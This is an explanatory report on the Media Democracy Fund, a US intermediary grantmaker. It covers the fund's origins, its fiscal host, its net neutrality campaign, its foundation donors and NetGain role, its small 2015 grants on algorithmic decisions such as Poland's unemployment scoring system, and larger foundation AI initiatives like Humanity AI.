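# The Media Democracy Fund among funders of technology policy and AI accountability

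## What is the Media Democracy Fund, and how does it turn other donors' money into campaigns?

The Media Democracy Fund (MDF) is a US grantmaker in Washington, DC, that supports groups working on internet policy, digital rights and racial justice. Helen Brunner, a foundation consultant and former arts administrator, founded it in 2006. MDF is an intermediary funder, which means it raises its budget from other donors each year and regrants the money. Unlike the Ford Foundation, it has no endowment whose investment returns pay for its grants. It first worked on media ownership and internet access, and later took up online disinformation and the conduct of large technology companies. By late 2024 it counted AI among the technologies that were developing faster than policy. MDF is separate from Democracy Fund, the foundation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar created, though Democracy Fund has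 given it money.

Most of what is on record about MDF's founding comes from *Funding Net Neutrality Advocacy* (Lentz, 2016), an interview with Brunner edited together from separate conversations. The Albert A. List Foundation hired Brunner in 1996 to advise on free expression and the arts. That year Congress was about to pass the Telecommunications Act, which deregulated much of the industry, and Brunner persuaded the foundation to put $500,000 into advocacy on telecommunications policy. When List decided to spend all its assets and close by 2004, Brunner asked the board for a seed grant to continue the work. The board gave $250,000, on condition that other donors put in three dollars for each of List's. The matching money came from 11 funders and took slightly over two years to raise. MDF made its first grants, totaling $625,000, in December 2006.

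Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors philanthropy, instead writes that the Proteus Fund, another grantmaking charity, created MDF and later handed it to its present host. The centre also credits Proteus with the seed grant in its online encyclopaedia, InfluenceWatch. Proteus may have housed the new fund while List supplied the first money, which would make each account partly right. Brunner's account is better evidence on the seed grant because she was there and gives the terms.

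### A fund without a legal existence of its own

MDF is a project of the New Venture Fund, a registered charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. New Venture Fund describes a common form of this arrangement in which a hosted project is not a separate legal entity, but shares the sponsor's tax-exempt status and uses its accountants and lawyers. The project looks for its own donors, but the sponsor receives the money, is legally the grantee, and is responsible for how the project spends it.

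Two grants from the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, show how donors' money reaches MDF through its host, the New Venture Fund. The Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2016), an entry in its list of grants, records $200,000 for the support of MDF. A second entry, the Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2017), records $400,000 for one of MDF's campaign funds. Both entries name the host as grantee and mention MDF only in the line beneath.

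Each project hosted by New Venture Fund has an advisory board. According to New Venture Fund's *How We Work*, that board makes recommendations, while the host's own directors hold final legal responsibility. MDF's executive director reports to New Venture Fund's president. In return for this oversight, a project can start within weeks, whereas setting up an independent charity might take more than a year.

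The host's tax category also limits what MDF can do. The New Venture Fund is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, but it may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby much more freely and do some electoral work, but gifts to it are not deductible. MDF therefore has a sister project, the Media Democracy Action Fund, inside a 501(c)(4) called the Sixteen Thirty Fund. Private foundations supply much of MDF's money and face tax penalties if they pay for lobbying. MDF says on its website that it does not consult these foundations about lobbying and that none of them takes part in the Action Fund's grantmaking.

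### From grants to campaigns

Every summer MDF awards a set of grants, known as a docket. It does not accept unsolicited proposals, and a grant usually begins with a request from MDF's staff. In March 2018, the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) put the typical grant at about $30,000, with the occasional project above $100,000. In 2016, 85 percent of MDF's support went to the United States and Canada.

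Alongside the docket, MDF runs pooled sub-funds for single issues. Several donors pay into each one, and MDF makes grants from it under a shared strategy. It opened one on copyright in 2011, during the fight against two online piracy bills, and one on government surveillance in 2013. Brunner acknowledges that a single-issue fund is partly a way to raise money, since it attracts donors who want to pay only for that fight. A separate rapid response fund covers threats that arise between dockets. It usually pays within two weeks, or within 24 to 48 hours if necessary.

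MDF spends some of the money on connecting groups with each other. In its early years it worked with two activists in Oakland, Malkia Cyril and Jeff Perlstein, to design the Media Action Grassroots Network, in which regional "anchor" organisations recruited local groups and a central hub coordinated the regions. MDF funded both the hub and the anchors. Brunner wanted community groups to have equal standing with the established Washington advocates. The activists had explained that a grant for one staff member would not achieve this, because people first needed to learn about telecommunications policy from messengers they trusted. amalia deloney (who spells the name without capitals) ran the hub and later joined MDF's staff.

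MDF also teaches donors where money might be useful, through briefings, webinars and meetings. Demand for this may have weakened. In *Executive Director*, a job notice from late 2024, MDF conceded that major funders which once relied on it to spot new areas now had their own expertise.

The sums are small by the standards of the foundations behind MDF. It had granted over $25 million by March 2018, and in September 2025 its website gave a total of more than $50 million in "investments" since 2006. The second figure is imprecise. The job notice uses it once for investments and once for grants, and the passage about grants describes MDF as being in its sixteenth year, so the number probably dates from about 2022 and the true total is higher. The evidence for single years is better. In a farewell letter, French (2024), who left as executive director that May, reported that MDF had secured more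 than $9 million in 2023. In 2024 it paid out more than $4.5 million in grants and contracts.

### The net neutrality campaign

MDF became known through a campaign on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike and not block, slow or charge extra for particular sites. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the main net neutrality rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, had adopted in 2010. It did so because the FCC had imposed a common carrier's duties on internet providers without classing them as "common carriers", the category that covers telephone companies.

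That left the FCC two options. It could write weaker rules under Section 706 without changing how internet access was classified, or it could reclassify internet access under Title II of the communications statute and regulate providers much as it regulated telephone companies. Providers strongly opposed Title II, and the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, at first favoured Section 706.

Advocates asked MDF to collect the money because it could pay quickly and spend flexibly. MDF set up the Open Internet Defense Fund, whose first ten grantees ranged from the established Washington policy groups Free Press and Public Knowledge to the Center for Rural Strategies and the Latino group Presente. Brunner estimated that MDF spent about $5 million on the issue between the court ruling and the interview, including contracts, core grants and rapid grants. Brunner told Lentz that the only other organization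 making direct grants for the campaign was Voqal, which gave roughly $1 million in two instalments.

MDF first identified which groups could already do the work, which could do much more with an extra $50,000, and which had no capacity but would bring in people the campaign lacked. It gave substantial funding to one of the last kind, 18 Million Rising, which organised Asian American communities online and had never had funding for internet policy. It then arranged the participants into "nodes": online activists, civil rights and community organisers, lawyers and policy advocates, academics, businesses, and a hub for communications. Each node kept its own methods and allies. MDF provided a weekly meeting, shared notes, contract writers for groups without lawyers, and separate messages for conservative and progressive audiences. The Washington groups had at first told Brunner that they wanted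 money and did not need coordinating.

The hardest moment came when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, proposed a hybrid compromise that would have avoided full reclassification. The proposal gained support at the White House and the FCC, and by Brunner's account most of the coalition was ready to accept it. Brunner refused and pressed the groups to keep fighting for Title II, while admitting that this was "exactly the wrong thing to do from a traditional funder protocol perspective". Pressing them this way also fits poorly with social justice philanthropy, the tradition MDF claims, in which the people most affected are supposed to set priorities. In February 2015 the FCC voted three to two for Title II and strong rules.

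An appeals court upheld the rules in 2016, but the FCC repealed them in 2017 under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, as the campaign site Battle for the Net recounts. The FCC voted to restore them in April 2024. In June, the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit appeals court struck down the restored rules, holding that broadband is an "information service" under the statute, so the FCC had no power to regulate it under Title II. Brunner had held out for Title II and thought it the legal basis most likely to survive in court, but it survived only the earlier challenge.

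### Was it the nodes?

Brunner credits the victory to the node structure and the refusal to settle. Both explanations come from Brunner, who raised and spent the money and was speaking to a former colleague in philanthropy. Lentz's article thanks three other MDF staff members for their contributions. Nobody else in the article confirms that the coalition was about to give way.

A case study of one grantee partly supports the claim that MDF's early money built something useful. *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality* (Dunham, 2016) draws on interviews with a founder of that online activist group and some of its coalition partners. MDF provided the group's initial funding. During the campaign, the group was building a web page on each of the 535 members of Congress and helped organise a protest day in September 2014 that, by its own count, more than 40,000 websites joined. The group says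 its comment tool, which supplied a ready-written message, carried 1 million of the 4 million comments that reached the FCC. It had no Washington office and disliked permanent coalitions, so a loose structure suited it. But Dunham attributes much of the group's effectiveness to technical skill, and by 2016 its funders also included Ford, Knight, Yelp and Reddit, so MDF's $5 million fell far short of the effort's full cost.

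Others were pushing in the same direction. In June 2014, the comedian John Oliver urged a large television audience to write to the FCC. Netflix, Etsy and Tumblr, which had commercial reasons to fear paid fast lanes, joined the protest day. President Obama publicly backed Title II that November.

Brunner's explanation fits the events of 2017 even less well. The Open Internet Defense Fund was still making grants and coordinating coalitions, and it had $400,000 of new money from Hewlett that October, but the FCC repealed the rules two months later. A different party now held the majority of the FCC's seats, and the 2024 restoration followed another change of majority. A campaign can still matter a great deal when a regulator is wavering, as Wheeler was in 2014, but very little when the regulator has already decided. On this evidence, MDF probably helped turn a likely weak rule into a strong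 one, but how much the nodes contributed is unknown.

Capital Research Center interprets the same facts differently, arguing that the campaign was created by activists rather than by a groundswell of ordinary citizens. The pre-written comments partly support that argument. Still, a million people had to choose to send them, and Brunner openly describes paying organisers to find willing people.

### The host and its hidden donors

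A more serious criticism is that the New Venture Fund is a "dark money" group, meaning one that moves money into politics without naming the donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1 Billion in Gifts Attracts New Attention to the Rules on Charities* (2022) explains that a donor can give to the New Venture Fund, take a tax deduction and remain anonymous. The fund can then make grants to 501(c)(4) groups, even though the donor could not have deducted a direct gift to them. In 2020, when it took in nearly $1 billion, it sent $86 million to one such group, the Sixteen Thirty Fund. The law requires these grants to support charitable work, but lawyers told the Chronicle that charitable work is hard to distinguish from politics.

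The host's president, Lee Bodner, did not deny that donors can stay hidden. Bodner said that the fund follows the law, that groups across the political spectrum should play by the same rules, and that "it's not up to me to make the rules". Bodner also said the fund's work is nonpartisan and advances racial equity and democracy. This is a sound enough defence of the fund's legality, but it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy.

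The complaint applies more to MDF's individual donors than to its institutional ones. MDF has named many of its institutional donors, and private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, so a patient reader can trace that money through the filings. Gifts from individuals can't be traced this way. An outsider also can't read MDF's accounts from the tax return of its host, New Venture Fund, because the return covers all the host's projects together. New Venture Fund reported gross receipts of $887 million for 2023, about a hundred times what MDF says it raised that year.

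Until late 2025 the host, the New Venture Fund, bought its back-office services from Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy that Republicans in Congress had investigated for years. The attorney general of the District of Columbia also investigated the firm over alleged breaches of nonprofit tax law, and concluded in 2024 that the allegations were unfounded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025) reported in November that the firm was closing. A new company, Sunflower Services (2025), announced that it had bought the part of the business that served fiscal sponsors, with the New Venture Fund as lead investor and two sister charities contributing. New Venture Fund's *Who We Are* confirms that the fund is now a customer and part-owner of Sunflower.

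This means a company partly owned by MDF's host now handles MDF's administration, while the disclosure rules are unchanged. The position of MDF's lobbying affiliate, the Action Fund, is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Liberal dark money giant rebrands to dodge scrutiny, observers say* pointed out that Sunflower's announcement did not name the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which houses the Action Fund, as an investor or a client.

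## How does it depend on Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Knight and Omidyar Network?

Most of MDF's publicly documented institutional funding comes from the Ford Foundation. Ford, MacArthur and Democracy Fund have all paid MDF to run programmes or to coordinate the big foundations' work on technology, so they are far more its donors and partners than its rivals. Open Society and Knight belong to the same collaboration, but there is little evidence that they funded MDF directly. Omidyar Network has made no known direct grant to MDF.

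### Ford's grants

According to SourceWatch's wiki entry *Media Democracy Fund*, MDF grew out of research by Ford, the List Foundation and the Phoebe Haas Charitable Trust on how to increase philanthropic spending on media policy. The earliest known grant, listed in the Ford Foundation's *For the Media Democracy Fund, a donors’ collaborative* (2008), gave MDF $400,000 to build up its own infrastructure and communications.

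Ford approved at least 22 grants to MDF between 2008 and 2024, worth $21,995,760. Nine went through the Proteus Fund ($5,282,500) and 13 through the New Venture Fund ($16,713,260). Capital Research Center was therefore right that MDF was previously housed at Proteus. MDF probably moved to the New Venture Fund between November 2012 and March 2014.

| Approved | Amount | Period | Host | Main purpose |
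|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | $400,000 | Apr 2008–Apr 2010 | Proteus | MDF's own infrastructure |
| November 2008 | $675,000 | Nov 2008–Jul 2010 | Proteus | Funder education and support for media policy groups |
| September 2009 | $137,000 | Aug 2009–Jul 2010 | Proteus | Helping groups apply for federal stimulus money |
| January 2010 | $800,000 | Dec 2009–Nov 2010 | Proteus | Funder education and grantmaking |
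| November 2010 | $800,000 | Dec 2010–Nov 2011 | Proteus | Funder education and grantmaking |
| April 2011 | $270,500 | Apr 2011–Sep 2012 | Proteus | Media justice groups, including anchors of the Media Action Grassroots Network |
| October 2011 | $1,000,000 | Oct 2011–Sep 2012 | Proteus | Funder education and grantmaking |
| July 2012 | $400,000 | Jun 2012–May 2013 | Proteus | Grantmaking and research on digital rights |
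| November 2012 | $800,000 | Oct 2012–Sep 2013 | Proteus | Funder education and grantmaking |
| March 2014 | $1,225,000 | Mar 2014–Feb 2015 | New Venture Fund | Funder education and grantmaking |
| March 2015 | $2,250,000 | Mar 2015–Feb 2016 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors to internet rights; grantmaking |
| November 2015 | $297,260 | Nov 2015–Oct 2016 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors to internet rights; grantmaking |
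| June 2016 | $2,015,000 | Jun 2016–May 2018 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors; also core support for Demand Progress |
| June 2017 | $1,910,000 | Jun 2017–May 2018 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors to internet rights |
| August 2018 | $1,615,000 | Aug 2018–Jul 2019 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors to internet rights |
| June 2019 | $250,000 | May 2019–Apr 2020 | New Venture Fund | Managing NetGain |
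| August 2019 | $1,715,000 | Aug 2019–Jul 2020 | New Venture Fund | Attracting donors to internet rights |
| March 2020 | $1,650,500 | Feb 2020–Jun 2021 | New Venture Fund | Fellowships, grants, donor organising, policy advocacy |
| April 2021 | $1,335,500 | Mar 2021–Feb 2022 | New Venture Fund | Internet policy work; managing NetGain |
| April 2022 | $1,800,000 | Mar 2022–Jun 2025 | New Venture Fund | Internet policy work; managing NetGain |
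| March 2023 | $300,000 | Feb 2023–Apr 2024 | New Venture Fund | Managing NetGain |
| April 2024 | $350,000 | Mar 2024–Mar 2026 | New Venture Fund | "Tie-off" support, including for managing NetGain |

Some of the June 2016 grant went to Demand Progress, a group that campaigns on civil liberties and internet freedom, so MDF's own total is somewhat lower.

Ford's stated purposes for its grants to MDF changed. At first it paid MDF to build media policy groups and educate other funders. From 2015 to 2019, most of the grants were explicitly meant to increase philanthropic investment in internet rights, so Ford was paying MDF to attract money from other funders. From 2019, Ford also paid MDF to manage the NetGain Partnership, a collaboration that large foundations formed in 2015, and the 2023 grant was only for that work.

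Ford's annual support fell well before its final grant. From 2014 until early 2022, it usually exceeded $1 million. The April 2022 grant was for $1.8 million over 40 months, or about $540,000 a year if MDF spent it evenly.

### The other foundations

The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* lists two direct awards. The first, in 2019, supported MDF's coordination of NetGain for two years. The second, in 2020, gave a year of support to the Disinfo Defense League, a network MDF had just launched to counter online disinformation aimed at Black and Latino communities. *Disinformation Poses a Serious Threat to Democracy*, a June 2024 survey of funders, also mentions MacArthur's support for the league. How much MDF received is unclear. MacArthur gave the New Venture Fund $29.47 million between 2011 and 2020, but that figure covers 34 grants, including some for nuclear risk, the census and climate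 policy.

There is only weak evidence that Open Society funds MDF. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, appears to list Open Society Foundations among MDF's donors, along with Mozilla, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Wallace Global Fund, but it gives no amounts.

Knight's visible connection to MDF is through NetGain. This does not show that Knight gave money to MDF, because a NetGain partner could presumably support a shared strategy through its own grants.

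Pierre Omidyar was behind both Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, which are easy to confuse, but Democracy Fund is the one with a record of supporting MDF. It paid for work on NetGain and for bringing groups led by people of colour into debates about online platforms. It also supported the Disinfo Defense League and the Unicorn Fund, an experimental award for grassroots leaders who face attacks for speaking out. Another grant went to the Digital Equity and Opportunity Initiative, which MDF opened in 2022 to help state coalitions influence how governments spend federal broadband money.

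Democracy Fund Voice, Democracy Fund's lobbying affiliate, also gave to MDF's lobbying affiliate, the Media Democracy Action Fund. Democracy Fund Voice's *Disinfo Defense League* (2023) records $350,000 over three years for the league.

Other foundations supported MDF too. The Rockefeller Foundation (2021) also funded the Disinfo Defense League, an MDF programme that by then had support from several of the country's best-known foundations. The Hewlett Foundation gave MDF $400,000 in both May 2014 and July 2015, and $200,000 in July 2016. In 2017 it gave $400,000 for one of MDF's campaign funds, bringing its known support over those four years to $1.4 million. Hewlett valued MDF both for making grants and for coordinating the groups that received them.

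### How NetGain works

In February 2015 a group of large US foundations publicly committed to work together on the problems of the digital age. The NetGain Partnership grew from that commitment. InfluenceWatch names Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Democracy Fund among its members as of 2023. Each partner pledges resources and agrees to learn about new issues with the others. The partners choose themes together, then draw up strategic frameworks to guide what each of them funds. Some of the money goes into pooled funds.

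According to MacArthur's 2019 award, NetGain launched a new "challenge" each year on a question about technology and the public interest, followed by expert meetings, public events, research and grants. In 2016, for example, the partnership committed $18 million to public interest technology, which includes placing technologists in advocacy groups. InfluenceWatch lists MDF among the recipients, so NetGain was funding MDF two years before MDF became NetGain's manager. In 2017 MDF began taking part in Tech Exchange, a fellowship that gives advocacy groups, most of them outside the United States, matching grants to hire a technologist.

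According to MDF, the NetGain Partnership chose a new subject each year until 2018, when it adopted a lasting focus on "digital threats to democracy". MDF took over as manager the same year and led strategy on the partners' behalf. The partnership classified the harms that online platforms cause, to give advocates and funders a common vocabulary, and used pooled money to fund early-stage ideas and campaigns. During the pandemic, MDF ran NetGain's rapid response. The partnership also worked to reduce the obstacles that academics face in studying platforms, and funded practical help for whistleblowers in technology companies, especially those outside the United States.

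French called the classification "widely adopted" and credited MDF's work with creating "new public interest sectors". Both are judgements by the person in charge, and neither is supported by a measurement. MDF's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the foundations, which supplied the money and had staff working on the same issues.

NetGain chose three strategies for 2024: platform research, regulation and governance, and educating other philanthropies. French added that MDF was leading a set of "finance-focused strategies" for NetGain, intended to reduce harm from technology using every tool foundations have.

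In the NetGain partnership, MDF was closer to a hired secretariat than to a fellow foundation. At least three members paid it separately for its role. Ford gave grants specifically for managing the partnership, MacArthur paid for coordination, and Democracy Fund supported NetGain's work at MDF.

### How deep the dependence went

The best figures on MDF's growth come from French's departure letter of April 2024. French, who had joined as deputy director in January 2014, wrote that MDF's funding had since grown by 400 percent, that MDF had redistributed more than $40 million, and that over 40 funding partners had supported it directly.

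If funding grew fivefold to reach roughly $9 million in 2023, it started at about $1.8 million a year. Ford's $1.225 million grant of March 2014 would have been about two-thirds of that. This estimate is rough because French did not say which years the growth percentage compares, but it suggests that MDF could hardly have operated at a similar scale without Ford when the net neutrality campaign began.

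By 2023, however, Ford's two current grants together came to under $800,000 a year, less than a tenth of what MDF secured. Ford approved $16.7 million through the New Venture Fund over French's decade, so unless it made grants that are not in the table, it supplied at most about two-fifths of the $40 million that MDF redistributed. MDF had found many other donors before Ford began to leave.

Ford approved its last known grant to MDF in the same month that French announced the departure. It was a tie-off grant, a foundation's closing payment to give a group time to adjust to losing its support. The grant was worth $350,000 over two years, and each year's share was about 2 percent of what MDF had secured in 2023. French did not mention the grant in the letter and described MDF as having "never been stronger". Nothing on record connects the two events, and Ford gave no reason for its decision.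 Ford may have needed MDF less, since MDF conceded later that year that large funders now had their own expertise.

But two percent probably understates the loss, because Ford labelled most of its grants "core support", which normally means money that can pay for salaries, rent and fundraising. A donor who funds a specific project, such as a disinformation network or a broadband programme, usually expects the money to be spent on it. French's letter stressed the lack of an endowment, and an organisation without one can have a record year for projects while struggling to pay the staff who run them.

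Having 40 donors protects MDF less if the largest of them plan together, and NetGain exists to coordinate its partners' spending. If several partners decide that platform accountability is no longer the priority, MDF could lose its management contract and several project grants within a year or two. There is no evidence that this happened in 2024.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because MDF advises foundations on where money is needed and could receive some of it. The foundations presumably understand this, and Ford openly paid MDF to attract more donors to the field. A harder problem is whether MDF could tell its donors things they did not want to hear. The finance strategies suggest it sometimes tried. Foundation endowments often include shares in large technology companies, so if those strategies extended to investments, MDF was questioning how its own donors made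 their money. French reported no results from the strategies.

NetGain fits awkwardly with social justice philanthropy because foundations choose its themes, although they say that civil society groups and researchers raised many of the questions. MDF could bring grassroots concerns into their discussions, and it seems to have persuaded several foundations to fund the Disinfo Defense League, a network of community groups, but the foundations still decided what to fund.

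### Is MDF still operating?

As of December 2026, this is unknown. French expected the work to continue "without any interruption", but in September 2025, sixteen months after French left, the Media Democracy Fund (MDF) still listed its executive director, chief of staff and grants manager as interim. An earlier biography in Nonprofit Quarterly describes the interim executive director, Jacquelyn Mason, as MDF's director of programs. Mason had previously led the expansion of the Disinfo Defense League. The long interim period could mean that MDF was short of money, or only that the search for a director had gone badly.

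MDF's website at that date described the Disinfo Defense League as an active network of more than 250 community organisations and NetGain as a current programme. Websites often go out of date, though, and NetGain's own site still listed the 2024 strategies as its current work.

Few grants are known after that. Ford's tie-off grant was due to end in March 2026, and Democracy Fund Voice's three-year grant for the league would have run out around then or later that year. Democracy Fund (2025) announced in September that it was changing its strategy and operations, but did not make clear how this would affect MDF.

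No closure notice has been found for MDF, NetGain or the league. The host's combined tax return may not show whether any of them has closed. NetGain could outlast MDF, since its members can hire another manager.

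## What has it done about AI harms, beside what the large foundations fund themselves?

MDF's only known grants specifically about algorithms date from 2015, when it joined Ford and Open Society in awarding $270,000 for research. Its later work on technologists and disinformation dealt with AI less directly. The large foundations have since promised hundreds of millions of dollars through joint AI initiatives that MDF is not known to have joined. But one of the small 2015 grants went to a Polish group that helped end a government scoring system.

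### The Polish scoring system

AI accountability work tries to make those who build or use AI systems answer for the harm the systems cause. In the Polish case, job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to employment programmes. The software used simple rules, not machine learning, but the case still shows what accountability work can involve.

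GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) explains that staff interviewed each person at a computer. The system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the final calculation determined the person's profile. People in the third profile could apply for very few kinds of help. Applicants did not know which details counted or how the system calculated the scores.

Help was already scarce in 2011, when fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received any of the programmes in question, so the algorithm was partly a way of rationing them. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the algorithm's rules with the law that authorised it and found far more differences than turning a legal text into code would require. Earlier scholars would have expected programmers to be responsible, but they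 traced the differences largely to the labour ministry and the employment services, where officials had made political choices in a system that was supposed only to apply the law.

Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, had won one of the 2015 grants to investigate this system. It published a report that October, using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016) wrote that criteria such as disability and place of residence led to discrimination. The group asked for transparent rules with a proper basis in law, and for a right of appeal.

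Panoptykon then persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to court. The Constitutional Tribunal found the profiling law unconstitutional in June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, and the government dropped the system the following year. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ruling rested on procedural data protection grounds, so it doesn't settle whether the scoring was discriminatory.

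MDF and its partners probably deserve only part of the credit for this. The Panoptykon Foundation (2015) announced the grant in August, only two months before the report came out, so the research was probably well under way. The data protection authority also criticised the system, and in an official evaluation 44 percent of job centre staff called it useless in their daily work. The two fullest accounts of the case come partly from people who wrote Panoptykon's report, though AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, credits Panoptykon with starting the Polish debate on algorithmic decisions. The grant probably helped a capable group do something it already wanted to do, which is still a good return on at most $25,000.

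### The other 2015 grants

The grants came from a call for proposals named Quantified Society. In February 2015, MDF, Ford and Open Society invited researchers, journalists and activists outside North America to study how algorithmic decisions were affecting people's rights. ESCR-Net's *Opportunity* (2015), a notice for human rights groups, listed awards of $10,000 to $25,000, with outlines due in late March and full proposals in May. The funders had chosen the winners by August.

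Twelve projects in ten countries shared the money, according to *Preserving Open Society in a World Run by Algorithms* by Haven, who worked on the programme at Open Society. One examined how Buenos Aires assigned pupils to state schools. Another, in Sri Lanka, examined the use of behavioural data to guide public policy. Privacy International set out to learn what data the City of London's free public Wi-Fi collected about its users.

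Singh (2015), in *ADC and Derechos Digitales selected as Quantified Society grant winners*, describes two more projects. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) would study a multi-purpose card that the Buenos Aires city government was introducing as part of its plan to become a "smart city". Derechos Digitales, in Chile, would study how employers used mass collections of personal data to profile job applicants and discriminate among them. It is unclear what either project found.

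The amount each of the three funders paid is also unclear. Ford approved $2.25 million for MDF in March 2015, the month after the call opened, so any MDF contribution may also have come partly from Ford.

### Technologists and disinformation

Two of MDF's later programmes bear on AI, though neither is an AI programme. Tech Exchange places technologists in advocacy groups, and MDF coordinates them as an international network. A Polish case described in GISWatch suggests why this could be useful. Campaigners won changes in 2018 to a formula that divided money for disabled people among local governments, but they had to argue on the formula's own terms to do it. They managed this without any known help from Tech Exchange, and MDF has published no evaluation of what the programme's fellows achieved.

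AI matters to the Disinfo Defense League because platforms use algorithms to choose what people see and anyone can now generate convincing fakes. The league brings researchers together with community organisers, trains its members and gives them material for responding to false stories. According to an MDF staff biography, it has more than 600 individual members. That figure measures the league's reach, but not whether fewer people in those communities were deceived.

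The September 2025 copy of the Media Democracy Fund's website lists no separate AI programme, and there are no known AI grants by MDF beyond the Quantified Society awards. Others may exist, since MDF often funds groups' general operations, and such a grant could support work on AI without mentioning it.

There is no known grant from MDF to the Algorithmic Justice League, which uses art and research to expose bias in AI. In May 2021 the Ford Foundation approved $570,000 for the league, more than twice the whole Quantified Society budget, and recorded the New Venture Fund as the recipient. Ford's grants to MDF appear under the same name because the New Venture Fund was the fiscal sponsor of both projects, which does not mean that money passed between them. In October 2025 Ford approved another $710,144 for the league through a different charity, Allied Media Projects.

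### The large foundations' joint funds

The first big joint effort was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which began in 2017 with $27 million. Knight and Omidyar Network were among its donors. The fund worked mainly through the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, but also paid for outside projects. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2019) lists seven projects that shared $750,000 in one round. Their subjects included AI-generated fakes and misinformation on messaging apps, similar to those the Disinfo Defense League took up a year later.

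In 2023 ten foundations announced an initiative alongside Vice President Kamala Harris, backed by more than $200 million. The Ford Foundation's list of members included Ford itself, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Democracy Fund, but not Knight. Each foundation kept its own grants rather than pooling the money, and agreed to align them with five shared aims, including protecting democracy and supporting international rules on AI. The foundations also presented ongoing work as part of the initiative, so it is hard to tell how much of the $200 million was new.

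Humanity AI followed in October 2025. It is larger and does have a pooled fund. Ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's list of them includes itself, Ford and Omidyar Network, but not Open Society or Knight. The Associated Press's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* (2025) identified MacArthur and Omidyar Network as the leaders. Omidyar Network is thus the only one of the five foundations to have joined all three efforts.

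Humanity AI's members make their own grants from the $500 million in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, work and security), and some of the money also goes into a shared pool. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages giving for other donors, runs the pool and is Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor.

The MacArthur Foundation's first set of its own grants was much larger than MDF's. It divided $10 million among eight organisations, with $2 million each for the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, and at least $500,000 for each of the others. The grant to AI Now, which studies the effects of AI on society, was about seven times the total for all twelve Quantified Society projects.

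The pool's first round came in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million that the partners had only set aside for a later competition, and the awards came to $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with community-based researchers. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with public discussions in libraries. MDF was neither a partner nor a grantee.

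*Who Controls AI?*, published by Siegel Endowment, one of the partners, argues for the principle behind these grants, that the people AI affects most should have the most say over it. MDF could have described the principle in the same terms. The first round fits it only in part, since the Council on Foreign Relations is not a grassroots group.

The later competition fits it better. Humanity AI (2026) opened the competition on 10 September and closed it on 21 October. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires that the people most affected set the goals and drive the work. Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million over up to three years, and may support campaigns against an AI system or attempts to build a better one. Projects that only do research are ineligible. The foundations still chose the subjects, which are education, work and culture. They left out Humanity AI's other two areas, democracy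 and security, which are the closest to MDF's own work. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

| | Money | Typical grantee | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF's regular and rapid grants | More than $4.5 million in grants and contracts in 2024; typical grant about $30,000 in 2018 | Advocacy and community groups, mostly in North America | MDF's staff and advisory board, under New Venture Fund's legal control | One docket a year; rapid grants usually within two weeks |
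| Quantified Society, 2015 | $270,000 in awards of up to $25,000 | Researchers and rights groups outside North America | MDF, Ford and Open Society | About six months from call to awards |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017 | $27 million | University centres; news and information projects | The donors, working with the two centres | Unknown |
| Initiative with Vice President Harris, 2023 | More than $200 million, not pooled | Civil society and research groups | Each foundation separately | No common timetable |
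| Humanity AI, 2025 | $500 million pledged, including partners' own grants; $18 million announced from the pool | Policy institutes, universities, journalism and advocacy groups | Each foundation for its own grants; the partnership for the pool | First pooled grants after seven months |

### What Ford's new strategy changes

Ford's role in this work became less certain in October 2026. Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, reported that the foundation's new president, Heather Gerken, would reorganise its spending around democracy and inequality. Its seven new programmes will cover racial justice, gender equality, public safety, the economy, democratic government, international cooperation and trustworthy information. None has technology in its name, although in April Ford still listed a programme called Technology and Society.

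Ford may still fund work on technology. A grant on disinformation would fit under trustworthy information, and one on biased algorithms under racial justice. Ford will publish programme details during 2027. From January, its staff will work in three temporary units that maintain existing grants while preparing new ones. A spokesperson expected about $700 million in grants in 2027. But some programmes will close, and Ford would not say which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose funding.

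Groups that depended on the Technology and Society programme therefore have reason to worry, even if Ford continues to fund much of their work under another heading. They may have to present it as a means to democracy or equality, and compete with groups that have worked on those subjects for decades. Gerken's promise of larger, multi-year grants for general operations would help the groups that Ford continues to fund. MDF has less to lose, because Ford's last known grant to it was due to end in March 2026.

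### Has Humanity AI taken over the pooling role?

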